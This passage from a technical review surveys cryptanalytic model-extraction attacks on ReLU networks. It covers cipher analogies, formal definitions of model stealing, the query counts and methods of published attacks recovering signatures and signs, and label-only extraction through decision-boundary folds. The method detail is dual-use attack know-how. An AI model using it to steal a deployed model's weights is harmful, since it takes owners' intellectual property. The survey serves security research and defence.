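The secret matrices are a smaller obstacle than they look, because cryptographers have also studied ciphers whose affine and nonlinear layers are all secret. The last row matters most. In a block cipher, changing a single bit of the input significantly alters the nonlinear behaviour, because designers make sure that any change reaches many S-boxes. Cryptographers call this diffusion. A ReLU network has nothing like it. Inside each of its linear regions,

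f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fδ,

where the matrix F stays the same for every change δ that does not leave the region. The two-unit network from the first section gives an output of 1 for the input (2, 2). Its output is 1.2 at (2.1, 2) and 1.1 at (2, 2.1). These three answers reveal the slopes, 2 and 1, and therefore the output at every other point where both units are on. Three answers from AES would reveal nothing useful about a fourth. Ito and colleagues name this local linearity as a key reason why extraction in polynomial time is possible at all.

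Carlini and colleagues listed three differences of their own in 2020, one of which is that a network turns a large input, such as a photograph, into a small output, such as a single probability. They suggest that a better comparison might be a message authentication code, a short keyed tag that lets a receiver detect changes to a message. But finding a second message with the same tag should be hard, whereas a classifier is meant to give all pictures of cats the same label.

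The second difference, which they consider the largest in practice, is that networks compute with rounded real numbers, while ciphers use exact finite arithmetic. Rounding makes the attacker's work harder, and much of their own attack would have been simpler with infinite precision. But real-valued inputs can also help an attacker. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies ciphers built from ReLU units, which accept every value between 0 and 1, although the ciphers were designed only for the bits 0 and 1. The abstract of a 2025 Real World Crypto talk, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that an attacker can break the natural constructions in linear time. A cipher that is secure on a digital computer can therefore be insecure when implemented as a neural network.

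Their remaining difference concerns what counts as a break, and it is the one that prevents a direct transfer of the definition.

### A useful model cannot look random

An attacker counts as breaking a cipher if they can distinguish its outputs from those of a random function. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody would care about such a result for a neural network, only about recovering its actual parameters. A more basic problem is that any useful model's outputs can be distinguished from those of a random function.

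An attacker can send ten photographs to the classifier that sorts them into cat, dog, fox and wolf, along with a copy of each in which one pixel is slightly brighter, and output 1 if the two labels agree in all ten pairs. A reasonable classifier will nearly always pass this test, while a random function with four possible labels passes with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty queries therefore give an advantage close to 1, yet the attacker has learned almost nothing about the weights. Customers run a similar test whenever they check that the service works, since a random function would be right on only a quarter of their photographs. A pseudorandom function is secure because known outputs do not help anyone predict new ones, and that property would defeat the purpose of a trained model.

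However, if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient method can extract all ReLU networks. Ozer and Yun (2026) point out in *Lecture 19*, their notes on a lecture by the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, that ReLUs can imitate any logic gate, so a fairly shallow network can compute a pseudorandom function. The natural constructions above leak extra information when someone queries them on inputs that are not whole numbers, but a clever design prevents this, and no efficient attacker can copy the resulting network from its answers. Such a network cannot do a task such as recognising a cat, though, and its existence is little evidence of how well a trained network resists copying.

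### What can replace indistinguishability

One option is to return to key recovery but ignore differences in the parameters that queries can't detect. Ito and colleagues define success as recovering the parameters up to changes that leave the network's behaviour the same. Carlini and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage by (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, so a copy counts if its outputs are close enough on enough inputs. Most work on stealing by training a substitute has a looser aim. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), for example, calls a copy functionally equivalent if its predictions match the original's on the owner's test set, whether or not the attacker recovers the weights.

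Vaikuntanathan's lecture counts an attack as theft if it produces a copy whose error is at most a constant multiple of the original's, using far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train the model from scratch. The lecture's first example is a classifier that divides the points of a circle with a straight line through the centre. Learning the line's position to within ε from random labelled points takes on the order of 1/ε of them, because only points close to the line help to locate it, whereas an attacker who can choose the points needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one thousandth, that is roughly a thousand examples against about a dozen queries.

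A second example in the lecture fits the definition less well. The model holds a secret string of n bits. It answers each query with the parity of some of those bits and is wrong with a small fixed probability. About n answers to random queries contain enough information to determine the secret, but the simplest method of finding it takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the best known algorithms still need nearly exponential time. An attacker who chooses the queries can find it in polynomial time with slightly more than n queries. This attack saves an enormous amount of computation but no queries, so it would not be theft under a definition that counts only queries.

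*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes another measure, based on money: an attack aimed at accuracy succeeds if stealing the model costs less than developing it. The paper estimates that labelling CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, would cost 2,400 dollars at 4 cents each. One published attack makes 20 million queries with synthetic photographs and no real ones, so it pays off only if a query costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs breaks even at 80 cents per query. By this measure, a model can become safe because the owner raises the price per query, or unsafe because labelling becomes more expensive, even if the model and the attack stay the same.

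### Formal definitions of model stealing

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, gave a definition close to the cryptographic form. A server holds a secret model f\* from a class of models that everybody knows, such as all linear classifiers. The attacker makes at most q queries and outputs a copy. An attack on the class has complexity q and confidence γ if

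Pr[ error of the copy ≤ ε ] ≥ γ for every f\* in the class.

For example, a linear regression model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them, so there is an attack with ε = 0, q = d + 1 and γ = 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also observed that the definition describes active learning, a known machine learning problem in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Any active-learning algorithm that may create its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries.

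This definition defines an attack, and the absence of such an attack is only a weak form of security, because a method that copied 99% of the models in a class perfectly and failed on the rest would not qualify. An owner would want a guarantee that every attacker with q queries probably fails against the owner's own model. But "every attacker" includes a program that happens to contain that model's weights and needs no queries. Cryptographers avoid this difficulty by drawing the key at random after fixing the attacker. Doing the same for a network would require a probability distribution over the weights that training might have produced, which this definition doesn't provide.

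Later frameworks added the defender. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) let the server alter its answers and give each side a utility between 0 and 1. The server's utility measures how close the altered answers are to the true ones, and the attacker's measures how well the copy predicts the true ones. In one theorem, the server answers with a coin flip on a set of inputs that makes up 2ε of all queries. Half of those answers are wrong, so the server's utility is 1 − ε. The attacker learns nothing about that set and, under the theorem's assumptions, can do no better than choose between two candidate models that disagree on all of it. The attacker's expected utility is therefore also 1 − ε. In this setting, the defense reduces the quality of the answers honest customers receive as much as it reduces the quality of the thief's copy.

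Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, developed this approach further. Their attacker has a way of choosing queries, an algorithm that learns from the answers, a loss function that measures how far the copy is from the original, and side information, such as the architecture or some extra data. The defender has a mechanism that perturbs the answers, a loss function of its own, and side information about the attacker. The defender's utility loss is the average difference between true and perturbed answers, and Wang and colleagues compare two defences only if they have the same utility loss. They let n(ε) be the smallest number of examples at which the copy's expected loss falls to ε, and define

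attack strength = limit, as ε → 0, of [ n(ε) from nature × cost per observation ] / [ n(ε) from the API × cost per query ].

If the ratio has no limit, the definition uses the lowest value that the ratio keeps approaching. "From nature" means collecting ordinary data and training on it. For an undefended linear function, a few exact answers determine the whole function, so the denominator stays fixed however small ε becomes. The amount of noisy data needed from nature grows without bound, so the attack strength is infinite. Wang and colleagues call such an attack potent.

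Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to formally define model stealing attacks and defences, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues had defined the attack seven years earlier. Their framework adds a measure of how much a defence harms honest users. The cipher game has no such term because a cipher's legitimate users hold the key. As a basis for a query limit, the framework has two drawbacks. First, attack strength describes what happens as ε shrinks to zero, so, like asymptotic security, it gives no number for the ε an owner cares about. Second, attack strength is a property of one named attack. Wang and colleagues also analyse defenders who don't know the attacker's learning algorithm, but the basic definition does not cover all attackers at once.

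*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) uses the vocabulary of cryptography most directly. Its "Knowledge Extraction Game" has a challenger, a budget of B queries, and an advantage, which is how much the queries increase the usefulness of the attacker's model. But the attacker knows nothing about the defence and always queries the input on which its copy is most uncertain. A bound proved under these conditions does not cover an attacker who knows the defence or chooses queries differently.

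### Does every useful model leak enough to be copied?

A survey of machine-learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, has a passage on why preventing model stealing is impossible. It credits the 2018 paper with showing that extraction is inevitable, on the grounds that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables it. The 2018 paper proves something narrower. Suppose that a server protects a classifier by sometimes returning a wrong label at random, and that on every input the probability of a wrong label is at most ρ, which is below one half. If an attacker could extract the undefended model with q₀ queries and a failure probability of δ, then an attacker can extract the defended one with

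q = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q₀ × ln(q₀/δ)

queries and a failure probability of at most 2δ. The reason is that the right label is still the most frequent one, so repeating a question reveals it.

The formula gives the number of queries needed as a multiple of q₀. In one experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted an undefended linear classifier with 64 inputs in 900 queries. For ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula multiplies those 900 queries by about 2,300. A more specialised algorithm needed 36,546 queries with that much noise, only about 40 times the original 900. Random errors that leave the service useful therefore do little to protect a linear classifier. But if some other kind of model had a q₀ of 2¹⁰⁰, the same proposition would be true and that model would be safe.

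The proposition also requires the server to be right more than half the time on every input. A useful server need not meet this condition, because customers care only about the inputs they send. It could answer unreliably near the decision boundary and remain accurate on average. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence of this type, the efficient algorithms failed. A cruder one, which learns from random inputs, still succeeded, but it needed about ten million queries to reach an error of 0.001. They named this kind of defence the most promising direction for future work, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's summary. For deep networks, they called the effect of each query very complicated to analyse and left the problem open. They also noted that for some classes of models, choosing the queries does not reduce the number needed compared with random examples.

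Other versions of the argument assume unlimited queries. Ozer and Yun call reconstruction inevitable with infinitely many queries, because someone has already shown that the model can be learned. Shafran and colleagues add that the attacker could try every possible input. An attacker could also query AES with all 2¹²⁸ inputs under one key and get a complete table of its behaviour, but nobody regards that as a weakness in the cipher. For a network that takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the complete table would have 2⁶²⁷² entries.

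Learnability gives a rough upper bound on the number of queries needed to copy a model's accuracy. If m examples were enough to train an accurate model, an attacker with m similar inputs can ask the API to label them and train on the results, so copying its accuracy is unlikely to take many more than m queries and can take far fewer. Wang and colleagues found that for undefended text classifiers built on language models such as BERT, queries amounting to 5% of the original training set produced a copy of similar accuracy. This bound does not apply to recovering the weights. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), researchers have not yet worked out bounds on complete extraction for many classes of models.

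### What the attacker already knows

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a bound that holds even if everything except the weights is public. This is easy to accept for the architecture. The attacks by Carlini and colleagues and by Ito and colleagues both assume that the attacker knows it. *Examining the Threat Landscape* describes such knowledge as common in experiments but untypical of real attackers. However, Carlini and colleagues observe that a few architectures account for most deployed models, so an attacker who has to guess has few to choose from. Both attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input. The principle doesn't require this assumption, because it concerns what the attacker knows and not what access they have. If a service accepts only valid images, a bound can rely on that restriction even if the attacker knows about it.

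An attacker's knowledge of the data is more troublesome. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line with one unknown slope, which an attacker can determine from two points. Suppose the owner adds a differently sloped piece of boundary on each side of the region where real inputs lie. An attacker who does not know where that region is must estimate five numbers and needs at least six points. With two extra pieces on each side, this attacker must estimate nine numbers and needs at least ten points. An attacker who knows the region can ignore the added pieces and still needs only two points.

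In realistic cases the gap is much wider. Shafran and colleagues estimate that, for CIFAR-10 models, a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the real data. If a model revealed nothing useful on other inputs, an ignorant attacker would waste nearly every query, and a proof that assumed such an attacker could justify a very large safe query budget. That budget would not be safe against someone with a few thousand ordinary photographs. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, access to realistic data mattered more than the method of choosing queries. They concluded that no defence can stop an attacker who knows exactly where the real inputs lie, unless it also spoils the answers that customers need. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that attackers with less knowledge often match or exceed earlier results that assumed more, which is another reason not to base a limit on assumptions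 about what an attacker doesn't know.

The analogy between weights and a cipher key fails if the attacker has the full training data and the training procedure. A cipher key is independent of everything public, so an attacker who makes no queries has almost no advantage, whereas an attacker with the data and procedure can train a model of about the same accuracy without any queries. A query bound could then protect only the exact weights, which differ from one training run to the next.

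A related open model has a similar effect. Many companies start from a published model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) defines an extraction game for this case, in which the model runs on the attacker's own device with part of the computation shielded. The attacker knows the architecture, the published model and the protection scheme, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and only the fine-tuned weights and the scheme's keys are secret. The published model is then the baseline, as the blind guess is in the cipher game. A copy may owe most of its performance to the published model, so the attacker's advantage has to be the improvement over that model, as in Dai and Dong's definition.

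## How many queries do the published attacks need when outputs are exact?

Published attacks on small ReLU networks that return their scores at full precision have used between 65,000 and about a billion queries. The count depends less on the number of weights than on the number of layers and chance differences in training. For most of the field's history, the number of queries was not what stopped attackers.

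### Why the slope gives a unit away

In the two-unit network from the first section, the output 2u + v − 4 changes its slope abruptly at each activation boundary. Suppose we add a third unit, w = max(0, x + 2y − 9), with an output weight of 5. Near the input (3, 3), u and v are both on, and w is about to switch on. Just before the boundary of w, the output rises by 2 for each step of 1 in x and by 1 for each step of 1 in y. Just after it, the two slopes are 7 and 11. The units u and v contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel when we subtract:

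(7, 11) − (2, 1) = (5, 10) = 5 × (1, 2).

Only w switched, and its weights are 1 and 2, so the change in slope is five times its weights. The position of the boundary gives the constant, −9, scaled by the same factor. The attacker doesn't learn the factor 5 but doesn't need it, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Researchers call a unit's weights, up to such a factor, its signature.

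The same reasoning works in deep networks. Close to any one input, the later layers act as a fixed linear function, so they only multiply the change by a constant. *Beyond Scalar Probes* states the principle for networks with several outputs. If two neighbouring regions differ in the state of a single unit, the difference between their tables of slopes has the form

Δ = c rᵀ,

where r is proportional to the unit's weights, as seen from the input, and c describes how strongly the unit affects each output. Every row of the table is a multiple of r, so a network with ten outputs gives the attacker ten measurements of the same quantity for the price of one.

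The change in slope does not reveal which side of the boundary the unit is active on. For every number z, max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), so a unit that switches on as the attacker crosses the boundary bends the output as much as its mirror image, which switches off. The two differ only by a linear term. The attacker still has to find each unit's active side, a single bit called its sign, because multiplying a unit's weights by a negative number changes the network. The need to recover these signs limited attacks for several years.

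### 2020: few queries, exponential time

Carlini and colleagues recover a network one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first. In 2020 they used this approach to recover the 100,480 parameters of a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The attack took 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million) and less than an hour.

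Three million queries are about 30 per parameter. A linear model needs one per parameter because it has no boundaries to find. Deeper networks need more queries per parameter. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each and 210 parameters took 2¹⁶ queries, or 312 per parameter. The deepest network in the paper, with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters, took about 206 per parameter.

A query count also means little without the copy's error. Jagielski and colleagues had attacked the same 100,480-parameter network with 2^20.2 queries, but their copy had a worst-case error of 2^5.1, or about 34. The later attack used two and a half times as many queries and reduced the worst-case error to at most 2^−24.7, a gain of roughly 30 bits of accuracy.

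Even an attacker who would accept a rough copy needs accurate measurements, because errors grow from layer to layer. Measuring a slope means subtracting two nearly equal outputs, which loses most of their significant digits. Carlini and colleagues found that this left an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer, which grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second and could completely prevent recovery of the third. They had to refine each layer with a separate method before moving on. Also, about half of a layer's units are off at a typical input. These units output zero, so a single point on a boundary reveals only some of the next unit's weights, and the attacker has to combine partial results from different points.

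Finding the signs was the main obstacle. When each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before it, the attacker can determine them one at a time. In general, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ of them. The number of queries for this search grew only linearly with the layer's width, but the computing time was prohibitive. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues later measured the difference on a laptop processor in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024). For a second layer of 30 units, finding the signatures took 42 seconds, while they estimated that finding the signs would take 5.4 million seconds, or about two months. For 25 units, the figure for the signs was a day and a half.

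Only the computing time the attack required protected a network with 256 units per layer, and that protection lasted only until someone found a better algorithm. These figures could therefore have misled an owner into thinking such a network was safe.

### 2024: the search disappears, and another obstacle appears

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023; published at Eurocrypt 2024) replaced the search with a statistical test. A unit lets small changes in its input through to the output only when it is on. The attacker can therefore work out which side of a unit's boundary turns it on by comparing the network's responses on the two sides at many unrelated inputs. This makes the attack's running time polynomial in the size of the network.

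The new method was tested on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. The old method would have had to try 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs in each layer. The new one found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. It also works when the API returns softmax probabilities, because softmax is smooth and leaves the abrupt changes visible.

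The experiment behind this result recovered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues treated the signatures as known, assuming the 2020 method would supply them. Foerster and colleagues note that Canales-Martínez and colleagues also reported running times without query counts, which made sign recovery still look like the slow part.

Foerster and colleagues combined the recovery of signatures and signs in one program and made some improvements. Contrary to the earlier finding, recovering the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time for larger networks, and recovering the signatures took nearly all the rest. The program extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, down from at least 150 minutes. The network was trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images.

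Networks trained on real data were harder to extract than networks trained on random data. Many units in a network trained on images are rarely on, so it is hard to find inputs at which they switch on or off. In one comparison between networks of the same shape, extracting the second layer took about 900,000 queries and 2 minutes for the network trained on random data, and 4.9 million queries and 77 minutes for the one trained on digits.

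Depth had a larger effect. Foerster and colleagues attacked several layers of 16 units with 16 inputs each, so every layer had 272 parameters.

| Layer attacked | Training data | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer of two | Random | 69,000 |
| Second layer of two | Digits | 192,000 |
| Second layer of eight | Digits | 527,000 |
| Second layer of three | Digits | 9.7 million |
| Third layer of three | Digits | 44 million |

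The last figure comes from a single run that lasted 19 hours. In the network with eight hidden layers, the attack had found 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth. Oddly, the table shows that the second layer was much easier to extract in the eight-layer network than in the three-layer one. The two networks started training from different random numbers, which by itself can make extraction several times harder or easier. The attacker's random choices also affect the result. On the three-layer network, one run recovered the second layer perfectly in 54 seconds, while three others took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 units wrong. Foerster and colleagues concluded that some improvements reported in earlier papers came from comparing networks that were not comparable.

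Foerster and colleagues also found that the new sign test fails on some units however often the attacker repeats it, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected more repetitions to fix any mistakes. This happens when several units in a layer have similar weights, so that no small change affects one without affecting the others. In an image classifier with eight hidden layers, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced the copy's test accuracy to about 95% of the original's. Five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 to about 27%. An attacker who works layer by layer can't produce even these flawed copies, because a single wrong sign prevents recovery of the next layer. Foerster and colleagues went back to trying every combination of signs for the doubtful units, of which they found at most ten in a layer.

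### 2026: eight layers

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found two faults in the attack's method. In *Navigating the Deep* (Eurocrypt 2026), they argue that the attack stalled at the fourth layer because the method gave wrong answers in deep layers, so a faster computer would not have helped.

The first fault is that the equations for a unit's weights often have many solutions in deep layers, and the 2020 method picks one that is usually wrong. To determine 16 unknown weights, the attacker needs the 16 values that enter the unit to vary independently, and in deep layers they often don't, because so many earlier units are off. The second fault is that the attacker can mistake a unit from a later layer for one in the layer under attack, because Liu and colleagues showed that a later layer's boundary can look consistent. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that such a boundary would give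 inconsistent results, which the attacker could recognise and discard.

They corrected both faults and replaced the search over doubtful signs with a combination of two polynomial-time methods. On the network with 1.2 million parameters, the earlier sign test got 15 signs wrong under a fixed budget, and the new one got none wrong when the attacker already knew all the preceding layers. The new attack was also tested on Foerster and colleagues' architecture with eight layers of 16 units. Given the layers before the fourth, it recovered over 99% of the fourth layer's weights that mattered, in 40 minutes and with about 26 million queries.

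The complete attack, which starts from only the architecture, worked on smaller networks. Liu and colleagues extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. For the one trained on digits, which has about 6,800 parameters, they used 182 million queries to find the signatures and 114 million to find the signs. That is about 44,000 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the shallow network of 2020.

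| Attack | Target | Queries | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Under an hour | Worst-case error 2^−24.7 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, 1.2 million parameters | None reported | 32 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
| Foerster and colleagues | Second of two hidden layers, 4,096 weights | 3 million | 8 minutes | About 32-bit precision |
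| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, 6,800 parameters | 297 million | 1 hour 47 minutes | Relative error up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, 25,200 parameters | 933 million | 19.5 hours | Relative error up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs |

The last two copies reproduce the original's output on only about three quarters of inputs, even though they contain more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output. In the larger of the two networks, a single missing weight in the fourth layer affected the output on 23% of inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of inputs on which no missing weight affects the output, and consider the share of recovered weights misleading on its own.

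More queries only sometimes raise the coverage. In a test that gave the attacker the preceding layers, doubling the number of boundary points raised the coverage of the 16-unit network from 71% to 80%, but that of the 8-unit network trained on digits only from 74.1% to 74.8%. Some of the 8-unit network's missing weights affect the output only where the attack cannot measure them. To learn the weight between two units, the attack needs a point on the second unit's boundary where the first unit is on, and no such point exists for these weights. Liu and colleagues call them unreachable by current strategies, which leaves open whether another strategy could reach them.

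The attack on the network with layers of 16 units failed at the seventh layer. Rounding errors from the earlier layers had accumulated so far that the attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, all with low precision. According to Liu and colleagues, this imprecision is the main limit on complete extraction, while for wide networks the main limit is the resources the attack requires. In 2020, the obstacle was the time needed to find the signs. In 2024, it was the time and queries needed to find the signatures, and after that it was the precision of the arithmetic.

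### What the attacks assume

All four papers assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as an input, and receives the raw output. They also assume that the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic and consists of fully connected ReLU layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Carlini and colleagues thought that most of these assumptions could be relaxed and that only the one about ReLU was fundamental. They also said that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack. Later sections cover subsequent work on those two defences. Papers from 2026 have weakened most of the other assumptions.

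*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, for fully connected ReLU networks. An attacker who guesses the wrong width for a layer gets results that contradict each other or contain meaningless zeros, and so can tell that the guess was wrong. Shen and colleagues tested this in complete attacks and concluded that hiding the architecture is not a promising defence, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on keeping a system's design secret.

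Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. The attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues does not work on all such networks, although they wrote that it would apply without modification because a convolution is a fully connected layer with many zeros and repeated weights. Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The output of these networks bends wherever two of these values tie, as well as where a unit switches, and the attack cannot interpret the bends caused by ties. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, describe several recent attacks that handle max pooling and deeper convolutional networks, and also remove the need to know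 the architecture. Each recovered set of weights is zero outside the patch the kernel covers, so its pattern shows the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. In their experiments, they identified every network's architecture exactly with only a few additional queries.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and use the same weights at each step. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extracted five of them, with up to three recurrent layers. They showed that the attacker can choose inputs that make a recurrent network behave like an ordinary one whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers, not the sequence length. In one experiment, they kept the target weights the same and increased the sequence length from 20 steps to 1,024.

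*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended extraction beyond ReLU to several other functions that a unit can apply to its weighted sum. Most of them also consist of straight pieces, so they have corners for an attacker to find. Leaky ReLU, for example, replaces the flat half of a ReLU with a gentle slope. Smooth functions have no corners, which is why Carlini and colleagues called the ReLU assumption fundamental. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Asselineau and others overcame this assumption for a broad class of functions at the Crypto conference in 2026. Their attack needs high numerical precision, however, and may recover only some of the parameters.

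Zhang and colleagues found a different attack, on services that run a model under cryptographic protection so that the server never sees the customer's data. These systems often use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around, like a car's odometer, when a value gets too large. Each wraparound makes the output jump, even if the network's own functions are smooth, and an attacker can use the jumps to recover all the parameters with much less precision than Asselineau and others needed.

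The attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, but many deployed networks compute with 32 or 16 bits. This assumption limits the attacks most in practice. *Beyond Scalar Probes* tested signature recovery at 64, 32 and 16 bits. Combining measurements from all outputs improved the results, most clearly at 32 bits, but some further refinements could make the estimates worse at lower precision. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) still described the polynomial-time attacks as dependent on high precision and limited to relatively small or simple networks, and considered them inapplicable to their own 16-bit convolutional models.

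**Arbitrary inputs.** None of these papers reports an attack that uses only valid images. Liu and colleagues let every input value range from −1,000 to 1,000. A narrower range would leave more units always off, like u in the first section's example, or always on. These units would be harder to find, but the attacker would also have less need to find them, since a unit that never switches can be left out or absorbed into a linear formula without changing any of the service's answers. It is therefore unclear whether restricting the inputs would increase or decrease the number of queries needed to make a copy that works on valid inputs.

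### Why a published count is not a safe limit

If an attack succeeds with 3 million queries, then 3 million is an upper bound on the number needed for that network. A safe limit would have to be a lower bound, a number of queries with which every attacker fails, including those using unpublished methods. An experiment with one method can't establish such a bound.

The published counts have also fallen quickly. In 2020 Rolnick and Körding's program needed 2²² queries, about 4 million, for the network with 210 parameters. Carlini and colleagues needed 65,000 in the same year. For a network with 420 parameters, the older program used 2²⁵ queries and still failed in all ten attempts, while the newer attack succeeded with about 140,000. An owner who had set a limit of one million queries based on the older result would have allowed seven complete extractions of this network. More recently, Zhang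 and colleagues reduced the queries needed to find signs by 30% to 74%.

Neural network extraction also has a much shorter record of failed attacks than AES. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues failed to recover the fourth layer of a 16-unit network in 36 hours. The following year, Liu and colleagues posted a method that recovers it in 40 minutes.

The counts are also averages or results from single runs. The concrete definition of security requires the attacker's probability of success after q queries, for every q up to the limit. An attack that needs 10 million queries on average may still have a small chance of success after one million, and a limit based on the average would ignore that chance. The large differences between Foerster and colleagues' runs suggest that such early successes are possible.

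An attack that runs out of queries partway can still recover some of the weights. In the network with 6,800 parameters, the first layer contains 92% of the weights because it connects to all 784 inputs. Liu and colleagues recovered that layer with less than 8% of their queries. A query limit set at a tenth of the published total would therefore have let them take most of the weights, though the first layer alone is not a working copy of the network.

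## Does extraction need exact decision-boundary information?

Attacks that use exact scores do not rely on the decision boundary. They find activation boundaries by measuring slopes, which an attacker who receives only labels can't do. This attacker sees only the decision boundary and can detect where a unit switches only at the boundary's corners. Label-only attacks therefore depend on the decision boundary. The attacker never learns its exact position, but a close approximation is enough and takes few queries to find.

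### Why label-only access looked like a defence

Chen and colleagues report that four earlier papers on attacks using raw outputs all described label-only access as a defence. Those attacks subtract the outputs at neighbouring inputs, which nearly always have the same label. A label also contains less information than a raw output. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is two bits for the classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog, fox and wolf. They add that this limit on a single answer is not a lower bound on what it takes to recover the parameters.

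The two-unit network from the first section, with the output 2u + v − 4, shows how much labels still reveal. Its decision boundary has three straight pieces: x = 3, where only u is on; 2x + y = 5, where both units are on; and y = 3, where only v is on. Along the first piece the output depends only on u, so the piece must be at right angles to u's weights, which gives their direction, (1, 0). The third piece gives v's direction, (0, 1), in the same way. If we write the network as p × max(0, x − a) + q × max(0, y − b) − c, the positions of the three pieces give four equations:

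a + c/p = 3

b + c/q = 3

p/q = 2

2a + b + c/q = 5

The solution is a = 1, b = −1 and p : q : c = 2 : 1 : 4. This is the original network, up to a common factor that cannot be determined from labels.

The calculation works only if the attacker knows which units are on along each piece. Chen and colleagues used similar reasoning in the first label-only attack on ReLU networks, in 2024. They found that n + 1 special on-off patterns reveal all the weights of a network with n units, but the attacker has to collect many pieces of the boundary and guess which patterns they belong to. For a network with d inputs and a chosen precision ε, the number of queries is about

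d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε).

The factor 2ⁿ is the number of on-off patterns that n units can have. The computing time grows even faster, as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. For ten units in one hidden layer, that is about 2¹¹⁴ steps. The attack also handles only two classes. Chen and colleagues extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on a single processor core, but these networks had very few hidden units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, puts the maximum at four hidden units. It also describes the number of queries in the 2024 attack as polynomial, which conflicts with the 2ⁿ in Chen and colleagues' formula.

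### Recovering a unit from the folds in the boundary

The attack that Carlini and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2025 needs only a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. It works with any number of classes and makes the same assumptions as the attacks on raw outputs, except about the form of the answers.

The attack uses the corners of the decision boundary, which are folds when there are three inputs. If a first-layer unit's activation boundary is the plane x = 1, the decision boundary bends along a line where it crosses that plane, like a folded sheet of paper. Many planes pass through one line, so a single fold does not identify the unit's plane. But if the decision boundary crosses the same plane elsewhere and folds in a different direction, only one plane contains both lines. With d inputs, a fold has d − 2 dimensions and the activation boundary has d − 1, and two folds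 are still generally enough for a first-layer unit. Deeper units need more folds, because some of the units in earlier layers are off at any given fold.

The folds do not show on which side the unit is active, so Carlini and colleagues determine this statistically. On the active side, the unit's changes reach later layers, so the next bend, where another unit switches, tends to be closer. In their test network, later units changed about 1.2 times as fast on that side. One comparison can easily give the wrong answer, so they take a majority vote over up to about a thousand folds per unit.

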